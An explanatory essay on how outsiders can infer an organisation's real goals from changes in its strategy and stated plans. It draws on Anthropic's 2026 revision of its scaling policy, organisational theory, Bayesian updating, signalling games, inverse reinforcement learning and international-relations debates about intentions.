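# Inferring an Organisation's Goals from Changes in Its Strategy and Stated Plans

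## Stated goals, working goals and changes of plan

Outsiders such as regulators, donors, customers and rivals often need to know what an organisation is trying to achieve. They can study its public statements and its conduct, and how both change over time. The question becomes pressing when an organisation drops a promise. Its leaders may have learned something that made the promise look unwise, circumstances may have forced them to drop it, their aims may have changed, or they may never have meant it.

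Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. The policy is a safety framework, an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when they appear. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment.

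Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a third-party review which found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

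News reports differ on what Anthropic originally promised. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's own wording, which said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a stricter promise to stop training unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's version makes the later change look like a larger retreat than the original wording does.

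### Goals, values, strategies and plans

In everyday speech, people don't always distinguish between goals, strategies, values and plans. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, university course notes on the sociology of organisations, defines a goal as a state of affairs an organisation tries to reach, and a strategy as the techniques it uses to get there. A value is a lasting view about what matters. It is more general than a goal, and people use it to decide what to do when two goals conflict. A plan is a set of steps someone has decided on in advance, and is more specific than a strategy.

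A city hospital can illustrate the difference between values, goals, strategies and plans. Its staff may value the health of the poor, have the goal of treating every resident regardless of income, pursue a strategy of small local clinics, and plan to open three of them by next spring. If the hospital cancels the clinics, it has made a change of plan, a switch in how it intends to reach its goal (in business, usually called a "pivot"). The hospital may still have the same goal and value, or the cancellation may be the first visible sign that it has dropped one of them. Outsiders can see plans fairly well but values hardly at all, so they have to infer values from plans.

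### Official and operative goals

The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished official goals from operative goals in *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), and this distinction is still the usual starting point. He was objecting to most studies of organisations in the 1950s, which took official statements of purpose at face value. An official goal is the purpose an organisation states in its charter, annual reports and public statements. An operative goal is the purpose its decisions serve. An observer finds it in the organisation's operating policies, which show how it spends money and which aim it puts first when two conflict.

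Perrow called official goals "purposely vague and general". They leave out the many decisions about how to pursue the stated purpose, the order of priority among several purposes, and the unofficial goals of groups inside the organisation. A hospital's charter may name patient care, teaching and research, but it will not determine which of these has its funding cut in a bad year.

Vague goals are useful to the people who write them. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, first published in 1975, described official goals as high in acceptance and low in quality. His example was the claim that all Americans are entitled to health care, which almost nobody objects to. An operative version would start to lose supporters because it would have to specify where the money comes from and which other goals go unfunded. Kerr observed that voters punish candidates who state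 operative goals and reward those who stay vague, so most candidates stay vague at least until the election is over. The UNC course notes make a similar point about organisations: official goals supply legitimacy, while operative goals direct employees and guide decisions.

Some gap between official and operative goals is therefore normal. Even sincere leaders have to rank aims that their organisation's charter leaves unranked, and someone can call the result a betrayal. Such a gap is weak evidence of bad faith. The evidence is stronger if the organisation sacrifices the same aim every time it conflicts with another.

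Perrow also tried to explain where operative goals come from. Every organisation has to secure capital, legitimacy, skills and coordination. Its technology and stage of growth determine which of these tasks is most critical, and the people who can perform that task gain power. In a hospital that mainly needs money to build, the people who can raise it will tend to take control, while in one that depends on scarce medical skill, the doctors will. The dominant group then shapes the operative goals according to the critical task, its own training and career background, and what Perrow called the "unofficial uses to which they put the organization". On this account, operative goals can change because the organisation has grown and a different task has become critical, even if no individual has changed their mind.

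An organisation's conduct can also mislead observers about its goals, because its reward system may produce behaviour its managers don't want. This is the main subject of Kerr's paper. He described the claims division of a large American insurance company that wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but generally kept quiet when they were overpaid, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" An outsider with only the payment records might have wrongly concluded that the company aimed to be generous. Kerr also allowed for cases where the rewarded behaviour is wanted, and listed hypocrisy among his causes. He noted that in many American jurisdictions defence attorneys largely fund the campaigns of judges who promise to be tough on crime. Those attorneys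 may be getting the conduct they want from the judges they fund.

### What "the organisation wants" means

To say that an organisation wants something is shorthand, and whether organisations have goals at all is disputed. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March wrote that "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not". Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, explains the argument that a firm is a coalition of people who want different things and never resolve much of their conflict. The executive acts as a political broker, who cannot end the conflict by paying everyone and getting them to agree on one overriding aim.

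Side payments hold such a coalition together. Some are money, others are authority or personal treatment, and a significant number are policy commitments. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy and organisations over finance and accounting. The promise is a side payment to one group, and it also determines what the school will then pursue. Cyert and March regarded this bargaining as the central process by which an organisation's goals are specified.

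If an organisation made a commitment to secure a group's cooperation, dropping it may mean that the group has left, that it has lost its bargaining power, or that the leaders have found another way to keep its cooperation. The people who asked for the commitment may have sincerely wanted it, while everyone else merely tolerated it. An organisation can therefore hold several goals at once, and the UNC course notes describe a common way of handling this, which is to attend to one goal for a period and then turn to another. Outsiders can easily mistake such a change of emphasis for a change of aims.

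The coalition view also makes evidence from inside an organisation harder to interpret. Cyert and March expected people to slant the information they give colleagues when they hope to sway a decision, and expected the colleagues to allow for the slant. An internal memo is one person's contribution to an argument, written for readers who could reward or block the writer, though it may well be more candid than a press release.

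It is still meaningful to ask about an organisation's goals, although the theory taken to its limit implies otherwise. Gibbons contrasts March with Herbert Simon, whose work led to models in which members share the same interests and struggle only to process information. Real organisations can be more rational than their members in some respects and less so in others. In some, a founder controls the votes and the budget, and the founder's goals predict a good deal of what the organisation does. In others, members bargain over decisions, much as in a parliament. Where the shorthand is useful, "the organisation wants X" means that the current bargain among its members, weighted by their power, reliably produces decisions that favour X. This can stop being true after a few members leave.

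### Patterns that nobody planned

Another reason for caution is that observers who see a consistent pattern in an organisation's conduct tend to assume that somebody intended it. Henry Mintzberg (1978) argued in *Patterns in Strategy Formation* that the usual definition of strategy builds in this assumption, because it treats every strategy as a plan made before the decisions. He redefined strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions", which let him study what organisations had done as well as what they had intended. One of the cases he reviewed was the carmaker Volkswagenwerk from 1934 to 1974.

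Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, turned the distinction between deliberate and emergent strategy into a continuum. At the deliberate end, the organisation carries out what its leaders intended, while at the emergent end separate decisions form a pattern that nobody intended. Real strategies lie between the two. The types they identified include the planned strategy, the consensus strategy (on which members converge without central direction) and the imposed strategy (which outside forces dictate).

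Suppose a university's departments each decide, for their own reasons, to admit a few more students who pay full fees. After ten years the university depends on those fees, and its president announces a new international strategy. The president is naming a change that the departments had already made through dozens of small decisions, even though the announcement looks like a change of plan. Searching the president's earlier speeches for a hidden intention won't explain the change, because it came from the departments.

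### Four explanations for a change of plan

If somebody did decide on the change, there are four possible explanations. Three come from the standard model of choice, in which an actor has a set of available options *C*, beliefs *p* about how likely each state of the world *s* is, and goals represented by a score *u* for the result of each act *a* in each state. The actor picks the act in *C* with the highest expected score, Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*). If a different act now has the highest expected score, then the actor's beliefs, the constraints on its options or its goals have changed. The fourth explanation is that observers had the wrong *u* all along, because the operative goal always differed from the stated one.

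In a hypothetical case, a foundation that runs a malaria vaccine laboratory has pledged to publish all its results and take out no patents. In its sixth year, it announces that it will patent its next vaccine and license it to a single manufacturer.

*New beliefs.* The staff have spent two years offering an unpatented vaccine to manufacturers, and none would pay for a factory when a competitor could copy the product. The foundation still wants to vaccinate as many children as possible, and its leaders have concluded that patenting the vaccine will achieve this.

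*New constraints.* The donor who covered half the foundation's budget has withdrawn, and licence fees are the only way to pay salaries. Nobody at the foundation has a more favourable view of patents than before.

*New goals.* Several founders have retired, and most of the new board members care mainly about the laboratory's size and standing. The founders meant the pledge when they made it. If the shift happened gradually, one appointment at a time, it is value drift.

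*The working goal always differed from the stated one.* The founders wanted a profitable vaccine business from the start. The pledge brought in donations and attracted idealistic scientists who would not have joined an ordinary company. Now that the laboratory has a product, the founders no longer need the pledge.

In the last version, a hidden goal doesn't explain the timing by itself. Dropping the pledge became worthwhile only after the founders' need for donations and recruits changed. So evidence of a new constraint does not rule out a goal that always differed from the stated one. Leaders in all four situations could also put out the same press release about hard lessons and funding pressure. The situations differ in what would reverse the decision, and in what the foundation would do if it came to hold something far more valuable.

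| Explanation | What would bring the pledge back | What the foundation would do with a vaccine that every government urgently needs |
|---|---|---|
| New beliefs | Evidence that manufacturers will build without a patent | Whatever its leaders think will vaccinate the most people |
| New constraints | A new donor | Publish the recipe, once money is no longer short |
| New goals | A different board | Use the vaccine to expand the laboratory |
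| A goal that always differed | A renewed need for donations or goodwill | Sell at the highest price it can get |

In real cases, the motives are usually mixed. One board member may vote for the patent because the talks with manufacturers failed, another because they worry about meeting payroll, and a third because they already wanted it and now have an excuse.

Anthropic's stated reasons are mostly about constraints, but they also rest on a belief that a pause by one company would achieve little. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Many of the people Mowshowitz described now expect some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with business plans, which is a claim about the company's operative goals. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the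 release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This counts against the harshest reading, since holding back a product normally costs a company sales. It does not restore the old promise, because withholding a model from general release is different from halting the training of a more powerful one. How much such an act should change an observer's view depends on its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. Costly signals count most, because an organisation with a different goal would lose too much by copying them.

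### Why a powerful capability raises the stakes

People who study AI companies worry about the right-hand column of the table. An organisation builds its record while it depends on customers, investors, regulators and staff, any of whom can punish it for bad conduct. Under that pressure, an organisation that cares about the public and one that only needs the public's goodwill may behave identically for years. A capability that frees an organisation from this dependence, such as a decisive lead in a technology that everyone else needs, also removes the conditions that produced the good record. Past conduct is then a poor guide to how the organisation will make the decisions that matter most.

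Leaders with this kind of power may still depend on their colleagues. Gibbons quotes the management theorist Chester Barnard, who wrote in 1938 that good executives do not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. Employees who joined because of a promise can refuse to work against it, or leave. This limits what leaders can do and is one reason to watch who stays and who leaves. The limit is weaker if the capability can do the employees' work.

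Outsiders can correct ordinary misjudgements about organisations. A donor who trusted the wrong charity can stop giving, and a regulator can tighten a licence after the first abuse. Those remedies may no longer work if the organisation has meanwhile gained enough power to ignore donors and regulators. But suspicion is also harmful, because outsiders who treat every change of plan as proof of a hidden goal give leaders a reason to keep following plans they know to be wrong, and may withdraw support from the organisation that would have used the capability best.

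## What a change of plan can reveal in theory

Outsiders can trust an organisation for too long or give up on it too soon, so they need some way to decide how far a change of plan should move their opinion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, offers one. In its odds form, it compares two hypotheses about the organisation's goal, *G*₁ and *G*₂, after an event *E*:

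*P*(*G*₁ | *E*) / *P*(*G*₂ | *E*) = [*P*(*G*₁) / *P*(*G*₂)] × [*P*(*E* | *G*₁) / *P*(*E* | *G*₂)]

The left-hand side is the odds after the event, the first bracket is the odds before it, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds do not change, however alarming the event looks, because the organisation was equally likely to act that way under either goal.

### A worked example

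Suppose an observer is 70% confident that the hypothetical vaccine foundation that pledged to take out no patents has a public-benefit goal, to vaccinate as many children as possible, and 30% confident that it has a revenue goal. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and another observer could defend different ones.

The foundation first accepts a large investment to expand its laboratory. The observer thinks it would do so with probability 0.8 if it had the public-benefit goal and 0.95 if it had the revenue goal. Multiplying the starting odds of 2.33 by 0.8/0.95 gives 1.96, so the probability of the public-benefit goal falls only slightly, from 70% to 66%.

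The foundation then drops its pledge without replacing it. The observer gives this a probability of 0.1 under the public-benefit goal and 0.4 under the revenue goal, so confidence in the public-benefit goal falls to 33%. Replacing the pledge with an equally costly restraint, such as a binding promise to sell the vaccine at cost in poor countries, would have raised confidence to 80% if the observer had given that a probability of 0.2 under the public-benefit goal and 0.1 under the revenue goal.

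| Event | Probability under the public-benefit goal | Probability under the revenue goal | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the public-benefit goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a large investment | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 66% |
| Then drops the pledge without replacement | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Or replaces it with an equally costly restraint | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 80% |
| Or keeps it | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 73% |

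The last row assumes that the foundation must keep the pledge, drop it or replace it. Keeping it is only mildly reassuring, because a foundation that wanted revenue would also keep it half the time. Replacing it breaks the foundation's word but is more reassuring, because a foundation that wanted revenue would rarely replace one expensive restraint with another.

The result depends heavily on the probabilities the observer assigns. If the observer thought that a public-minded foundation would drop the pledge with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, confidence would fall only to 50%. The result also depends on the observer's initial confidence, so two people who agree about what an event means can still disagree about the organisation. After the investment and the dropped pledge, someone who began at 90% would still be at 65%, while someone who began at 50% would be at 17%.

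The likelihoods account for new beliefs and new constraints. The 0.1 already includes the chance that a public-minded foundation ran out of money or learned that no manufacturer would make an unpatented vaccine. If the observer then discovers that the main donor withdrew, dropping the pledge becomes more probable under both goals, perhaps 0.5 for the public-minded goal and 0.7 for the other. Dropping the pledge is still evidence against the public-minded goal, but it is weaker evidence, so confidence in that goal falls from 66% to 58% instead of to 33%.

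The example concerns the foundation's goal when it dropped the pledge. It can't show whether a revenue goal is new or was there from the start, since either would produce the same conduct now. To tell these apart, the observer needs evidence from when the founders made the pledge, such as their private letters or the terms they offered early investors.

### Money, staff and other convergent means

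The investment was weak evidence about the organisation's goals because money is a convergent means, useful for almost any goal. Other convergent means include staff, computing power and political influence. A foundation that wants to save children and one that wants to sell vaccines at the highest price both need a laboratory. Both will try to raise money, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

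Observers can overstate such evidence by counting it repeatedly. If they treated ten rounds of fundraising as ten independent events, each with the ratio of 0.84, their confidence would fall from 70% to about 30%. But a foundation that has opened a large laboratory will need more money next year whatever its goal, so the later rounds add much less evidence than the first. The same applies to the investment and the dropped pledge. If the investors demanded patents as a condition, the observer has to estimate how likely the foundation was to drop the pledge once it had taken their money.

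The terms of a deal usually reveal more about an organisation's goals than the deal's size does. A foundation that aims to benefit the public has a reason to refuse an investor who wants control over prices, while one that aims to raise revenue may not mind. An organisation also reveals something about its goals if it keeps acquiring resources that don't serve its stated goal, or gives up part of that goal to acquire them.

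A related difficulty is that one act could serve several aims. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, discusses this problem for governments trying to work out whether a rising power's goals are compatible with their own. China's push for control of the South China Sea could be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity, and the United States cares a great deal about some of these and little about others. A state with incompatible goals will claim whichever motive worries its audience least, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its aggression in the 1930s as ethnic reunification. The observer knows neither what the state wants on each issue nor how much it cares about each, which Yoder compares to an equation with two unknowns. An organisation that drops a promise has a similar incentive to describe the change as a narrow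 operational matter.

### Cheap talk

The foundation's press release about the change is cheap talk if the foundation would face no penalty for a false statement. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed speaker sends such a message to a listener, who then chooses an action that affects them both. How much the speaker can credibly communicate depends on how closely their interests agree.

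Suppose a company knows how dangerous its product is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger, and the company wants rules that are weaker by 0.1. The regulator could not trust an exact figure, because the company would always understate the danger. But the company can credibly report whether the danger is "low", meaning below 0.7, or "high". The regulator then sets a strictness of 0.35 or 0.85, the midpoint of each range. If the danger is 0.8, the company wants a strictness of 0.7, so it truthfully reports "high" because 0.85 is closer to 0.7 than 0.35 is. Once the gap between the two sides' preferred rules reaches 0.25, the regulator can learn nothing from the company's reports.

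A partly trusted speaker may therefore be able to make only vague statements credibly, and a listener who suspects that the speaker's interests are far from their own should learn nothing from what the speaker says. These results assume listeners who understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule, the only kind that Little (2023) considers in an overview of formal models of persuasion. Real audiences may be more credulous, which would give an organisation with a hidden goal a reason to keep making statements.

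A statement can also indirectly harm whoever makes it. Yoder describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that says it cares more about the first issue gives up its chance of concessions on the second, so the statement is credible. The same could apply to an organisation that publicly ranks its aims. If the foundation says it will put low prices ahead of research, it may lose the scientists who joined for the research, so an observer can take the statement more seriously than a promise to pursue both.

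### Costly signals

In an influential 1973 paper on job markets, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal information that a statement can't. In his simplest example, employers can't see which workers are productive. Productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, while a year of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and anyone else 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to everyone with at least 1.5 years of education and 1 to the rest. Getting that education raises any worker's wage by 1, but it costs productive workers 0.75 and the others 1.5, so only productive workers get it. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart, even if it teaches the workers nothing.

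A costly signal therefore has to hurt an imitator more than it hurts a sincere sender, and its overall expense matters less. Suppose the foundation irrevocably published its vaccine recipe. It would lose the revenue it wanted if revenue were its goal, whereas if its goal were public benefit, it would lose only the licence fees it might have spent on further work.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways national leaders can make their intentions credible. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, usually because voters at home would punish them. A sincere leader loses nothing by tying their hands, since they intend to keep the commitment anyway. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal and do better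 on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that Fearon's pair leaves two possibilities out. A signal's cost can fall now or later, and it can be either fixed or dependent on what the sender does next, which gives four combinations. Applied to the foundation, they might look like this:

| | Fixed cost | Cost that depends on later conduct |
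|---|---|---|
| Paid now | *Sunk cost*: it spends its reserves on a public archive of its results | *Reducible cost*: it builds a factory that pays for itself only if it makes cheap vaccine in bulk |
| Paid later | *Instalment cost*: it pays for outside audits every year | *Tied hands*: it must refund its donors if it takes out a patent |

Quek points out that instalment costs can create their own commitment problem, because the sender may stop paying. The foundation could cancel the audits in a bad year, so their credibility may depend on a contract that prevents it from doing so. Of the four kinds of cost in Quek's experiments, all but reducible costs made people more inclined to believe a signal only when the cost was high.

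Signals of restraint are harder to send than threats. Yoder argues that they usually harm sincere senders too. A peaceful state that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to everyone, including third parties, so it may choose not to. Companies face a similar problem, because a pledge to pause while competitors continue, like the one Anthropic dropped in 2026, puts even a company that means it at a disadvantage. An organisation's failure to send such a signal is therefore fairly weak evidence that it has a bad goal.

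Tying hands is also a poor way to signal restraint, because it requires an audience that will punish a broken promise. Yoder notes that domestic audiences with hawkish views are unlikely to punish a leader who abandons a concession to a rival. An organisation's investors may likewise be pleased when it drops a restraint that was reducing their returns. *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief on AI and international signalling from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes costly signals as pledges that would bring political, reputational or financial harm if broken. An observer should ask who would penalise the organisation for breaking such a pledge, and whether they would want to.

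### Promises about the future

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a 2023 statement of how the company intended to handle artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level), was a pledge of this kind. Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared it to an imaginary climate statement from the oil company ExxonMobil. In it, ExxonMobil consults leading environmentalists and promises to do everything they want once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist might welcome the statement, then wonder whether there is any single point at which the threat becomes real and whether ExxonMobil would ever admit to having reached it.

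A company can publish a promise of this kind and carry on with business as usual, whether or not it sincerely plans to become cautious later. Alexander nevertheless found the promise more believable from OpenAI than from an oil company, because there are real arguments for moving fast first and slowing down later. One is that a company with a two-year lead over less careful rivals should save it for the period just before AI becomes dangerous, when extra time for safety research would be most useful. Alexander doubted this, partly because rivals had repeatedly caught up with whoever was ahead. The plan also required companies to give up profitable releases just when their lead was most valuable.

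Alexander proposed turning some of the talk into a costly signal. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building such an AI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander asked who would judge those odds and who would decide which projects counted as safety-conscious. He wanted firmer triggers and a description of what the company would do when they were met, comparable to a legally binding promise by ExxonMobil to change course at exactly 1.5 degrees of warming. A precise trigger ties the company's hands because outsiders can see if it fails to act once the trigger is met. It also makes a later change of plan more informative, since the company can't claim that the trigger hasn't been met yet.

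A sincere organisation may have good reasons to avoid a precise trigger, because it can't foresee what it will learn. Yoder, drawing on Fearon, notes that honest senders will send the strongest signal available when doing so has no downside for them, so a half-hearted signal then suggests weakness. That inference is unsafe when a pledge of restraint would bind a sincere organisation to a mistake. An escape clause counts against the organisation mainly when it covers situations the organisation could easily have specified in advance.

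### Goals and mistakes

Inferring a goal from a costly signal assumes that the sender knows what it is doing. But an organisation may act against its own goal by mistake, so an observer who sees only its conduct has to estimate both the goal and how well the organisation pursues it. AI researchers study a formal version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the reward an agent is seeking from the agent's behaviour.

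*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an agent's behaviour alone doesn't determine its goal. The paper describes an agent by a reward function *R*, which represents its goal, and a planner *p*, which represents all its reasoning, including its biases and errors. The planner turns the goal into the agent's behaviour π, so *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows π and wants to recover *R*, but for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would turn that goal into that behaviour.

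Their proof allows some strange explanations. The foundation may act as it does without having any goal. It may value each act for its own sake at the moment of acting. It may even want the opposite of everything it does and always choose the worst option by its own standards. For any sensible account of the foundation, reversing both the goal and the reasoning gives another account that predicts exactly the same conduct, so observing more of its conduct would not help to decide between them.

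Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the true goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and a planner together. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to that length, so a reasonable goal and its opposite are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the strange explanations tend to be simpler than the reasonable one, which has to specify human biases in detail.

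People do rule out the theory that a vaccine foundation is trying to spread malaria and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The result matters in practice when observers don't share these assumptions, because they can then explain the same conduct differently. Suppose the foundation's vaccine reaches rich countries five years before poor ones. Someone who thinks highly of its managers will infer that they intended the delay, while someone who thinks they are disorganised will infer that they bungled the distribution.

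An observer can learn something by checking whether the mistakes are selective. Incompetence is a plausible explanation if the managers also collect their own licence fees late, but less plausible if they collect every fee on time and lose only the paperwork for poor countries. Even this test assumes that the foundation is about equally competent at both tasks.

### What a second environment adds

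Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows how good the agent's reasoning is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied an agent that usually picks the better option and sometimes picks a worse one, with large mistakes rarer than small ones. They assumed that the observer knows the agent's behaviour perfectly, along with how its acts change its situation. For two possible acts *a* and *b* in a situation *s*, their formula implies:

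λ log [π(*a* | *s*) / π(*b* | *s*)] = [*f*(*s*, *a*) − *f*(*s*, *b*)] + γ [*V*(*a*) − *V*(*b*)]

The left-hand side measures how much more often the agent chooses *a* than *b*, and λ is how noisy its choices are. The first bracket on the right is the difference in immediate reward *f*, or how much more the agent values *a* for its own sake. The second is the difference in the expected value *V* of the positions the two acts lead to, and γ is the weight the agent gives to the future.

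Suppose that, over many minor discoveries, the foundation has published nine for every one it patented. With λ set to 1, the left-hand side is log 9, or about 2.2. The foundation may value publication itself at 2.2 and expect no later benefit. It may instead be indifferent to publication and value the resulting goodwill at 2.2, or dislike publishing, at −1, and value the goodwill at 3.2. Cao and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general. In a single environment, an observer can assign any values to the agent's future positions and still find a reward that fits its behaviour exactly.

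These explanations predict different behaviour if the environment changes. Suppose the foundation receives an endowment so large that goodwill no longer affects its future, which makes the second bracket zero. If it still publishes nine discoveries for every one it patents, it values publication for its own sake, but if it now does each equally often, it favoured publication only for the goodwill. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different weights on the future, determines the reward up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

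An observer can therefore learn more from a change of circumstances than from years of constancy. Ten years of good conduct under the same pressures may allow excellent predictions for an eleventh year like the others, but they provide almost no evidence about how the organisation would act if the pressures disappeared. The most useful changes remove the benefit that an act used to bring. A large endowment, for example, can make an organisation less dependent on the goodwill it earns by behaving well. If the environments before and after the change are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the behaviour become large errors in the inferred goal.

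Real organisations rarely meet the conditions for this result. The observer must have seen each kind of choice many times, but an organisation may drop a founding pledge only once. The agent's goal must also stay the same in both environments, and new funding often comes with a new board. An observer who treats the two boards as one agent will mistake a new goal for an old one that had been hidden. Cao and colleagues also assume that the observer knows the agent's pattern of mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer can't learn from behaviour. The two results are compatible, because seeing the agent in different environments helps a great deal once the observer has made an assumption about its competence, but can't replace that assumption.

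### Good conduct before power

Game theorists call it "pooling" when senders with different goals choose the same act, so that the act reveals nothing about their goals. An organisation that will eventually share its power and one that will keep it are likely to pool as long as both depend on outsiders.

An organisation that intends to keep its power can have a strong incentive to keep its promises until it is powerful. Suppose it could gain *g* by breaking them now, and *G* by waiting. If it breaks them now, outsiders will stop its rise with probability *q*, so its expected gain is *g* + (1 − *q*)*G*. It therefore waits whenever *qG* is greater than *g*. If the later prize is 20 times the immediate one, even a 10% chance of being stopped is enough to make it wait. The more valuable the future capability, the less an observer can learn from good behaviour beforehand. Once outsiders can no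 longer stop the organisation, *q* falls to zero and it has no reason to wait.

The effect on the evidence is just as large. Suppose that while the foundation depends on donors, its probability of keeping its pledge each year is 0.95 if it has the public-benefit goal and 0.93 if it has the revenue goal. Ten years of keeping the pledge would raise an observer's confidence in the public-benefit goal only from 70% to 74%. Now suppose the foundation stops needing donors and the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.3. One more year of keeping the pledge would raise that confidence to 90%, while breaking it would lower it to 29%.

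Yoder describes the same difficulty in American assessments of China. In the early 2000s, China had shown no significant wish to overturn the existing international order. But some observers pointed out that even a China with hostile goals would have cooperated, because cooperation let it avoid containment and keep growing. Its cooperation therefore did little to show whether its goals were hostile.

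Pooling has limits. Yoder reports that in models of reassurance, the states with the most extreme aims tend to reveal them early, because they value what they could take now too much to wait. An organisation that doubts it will ever become powerful also has less reason to wait. Weak organisations with compatible goals can also look uncooperative. A small state may leave a stronger one to pay for public goods such as open markets, and take on its share only once it has grown. A young company that leaves expensive safety research to a richer rival might be doing the same.

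Outsiders can try to reduce the reward for pretending to cooperate. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) models a declining state that adopts limited containment of a rising one without going to war. The rising state then meets some opposition however well it behaves, so one with hostile goals gains less by pretending. The declining state can also withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state does there. A funder could similarly give an organisation full control over one small programme before trusting it with a large one. However, hedging also penalises organisations that deserved trust, and a patient organisation that recognises the small programme as a test will pass it.

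### Whether outsiders can know intentions at all

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato is more pessimistic. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argued that neither the domestic characteristics of states nor their behaviour reliably shows what they intend. He explained his reasoning in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), an International Security policy brief based on that article. A handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they can keep those plans secret or lie about them. Aggressive states have reason to appear peaceful, and peaceful ones may want to appear aggressive to deter attack. Past actions are informative only if the leader, the leader's goals, the domestic situation and the international environment have all stayed the same. Even perfect knowledge of present intentions would not reveal future ones, because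 leaders may be replaced or change their minds.

Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied in the same journal, in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Glaser and Kydd had defended a more optimistic view in earlier work, which Yoder summarises. Kydd held that cooperative signals which separate compatible states from incompatible ones "will always be available". A state that wants mutual cooperation will accept more risk to get it than one that hopes to exploit its partner, so it can make a gesture so large that an exploitative state would not risk making it. On this view, failed reassurance suggests that at least one side has incompatible goals.

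Yoder's analysis of rising powers undermines Kydd's confidence. The gestures that would distinguish friendly states from hostile ones often require too much sacrifice from the friendly states, and hostile states will sacrifice more to appear friendly when they expect to become powerful. The analysis doesn't support Rosato's conclusion either. Yoder cites formal models in which signals remain informative enough during a shift of power to prevent full-scale preventive war between states with compatible goals, though often not enough to prevent lesser conflict.

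Rosato's historical evidence has a similar limit. *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics* (Irfan, 2023) reviews a later book in which Rosato examined five cases that optimists regard as their best, including the rapprochement between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906 and the end of the Cold War. He found that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other in all five. These cases are a good test of whether states ever become confident, but persistent uncertainty doesn't show that the evidence was worthless. A government can remain uncertain even after the evidence has moved its estimate a long way, for example from 30% to 75%.

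Much of the disagreement comes from treating confidence and usefulness as the same thing. How confident an observer needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that taking precautions does 5 units of harm and trusting an organisation with a hostile goal does 100. Precautions are then worthwhile whenever the probability of a hostile goal is above 5%. An observer whose confidence in a good goal has risen from 70% to 90% has learned a great deal but should still take them. If misplaced trust would do only 10 units of harm, because the observer could withdraw support after the first betrayal, the threshold rises to 50% and 90% confidence is enough to justify trust. Rosato's advice to stay on guard is therefore strongest where the damage would be irreversible, even if his claim about what evidence can show is too strong.

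Companies and charities are also easier to investigate than great powers. Courts can force them to hand over documents, regulators can inspect them, and employees can leave and talk. Irfan asks whether a state can have intentions, much as Cyert and March doubted that a firm can have goals. But if an organisation is a coalition, more people can reveal what its most powerful members intend.

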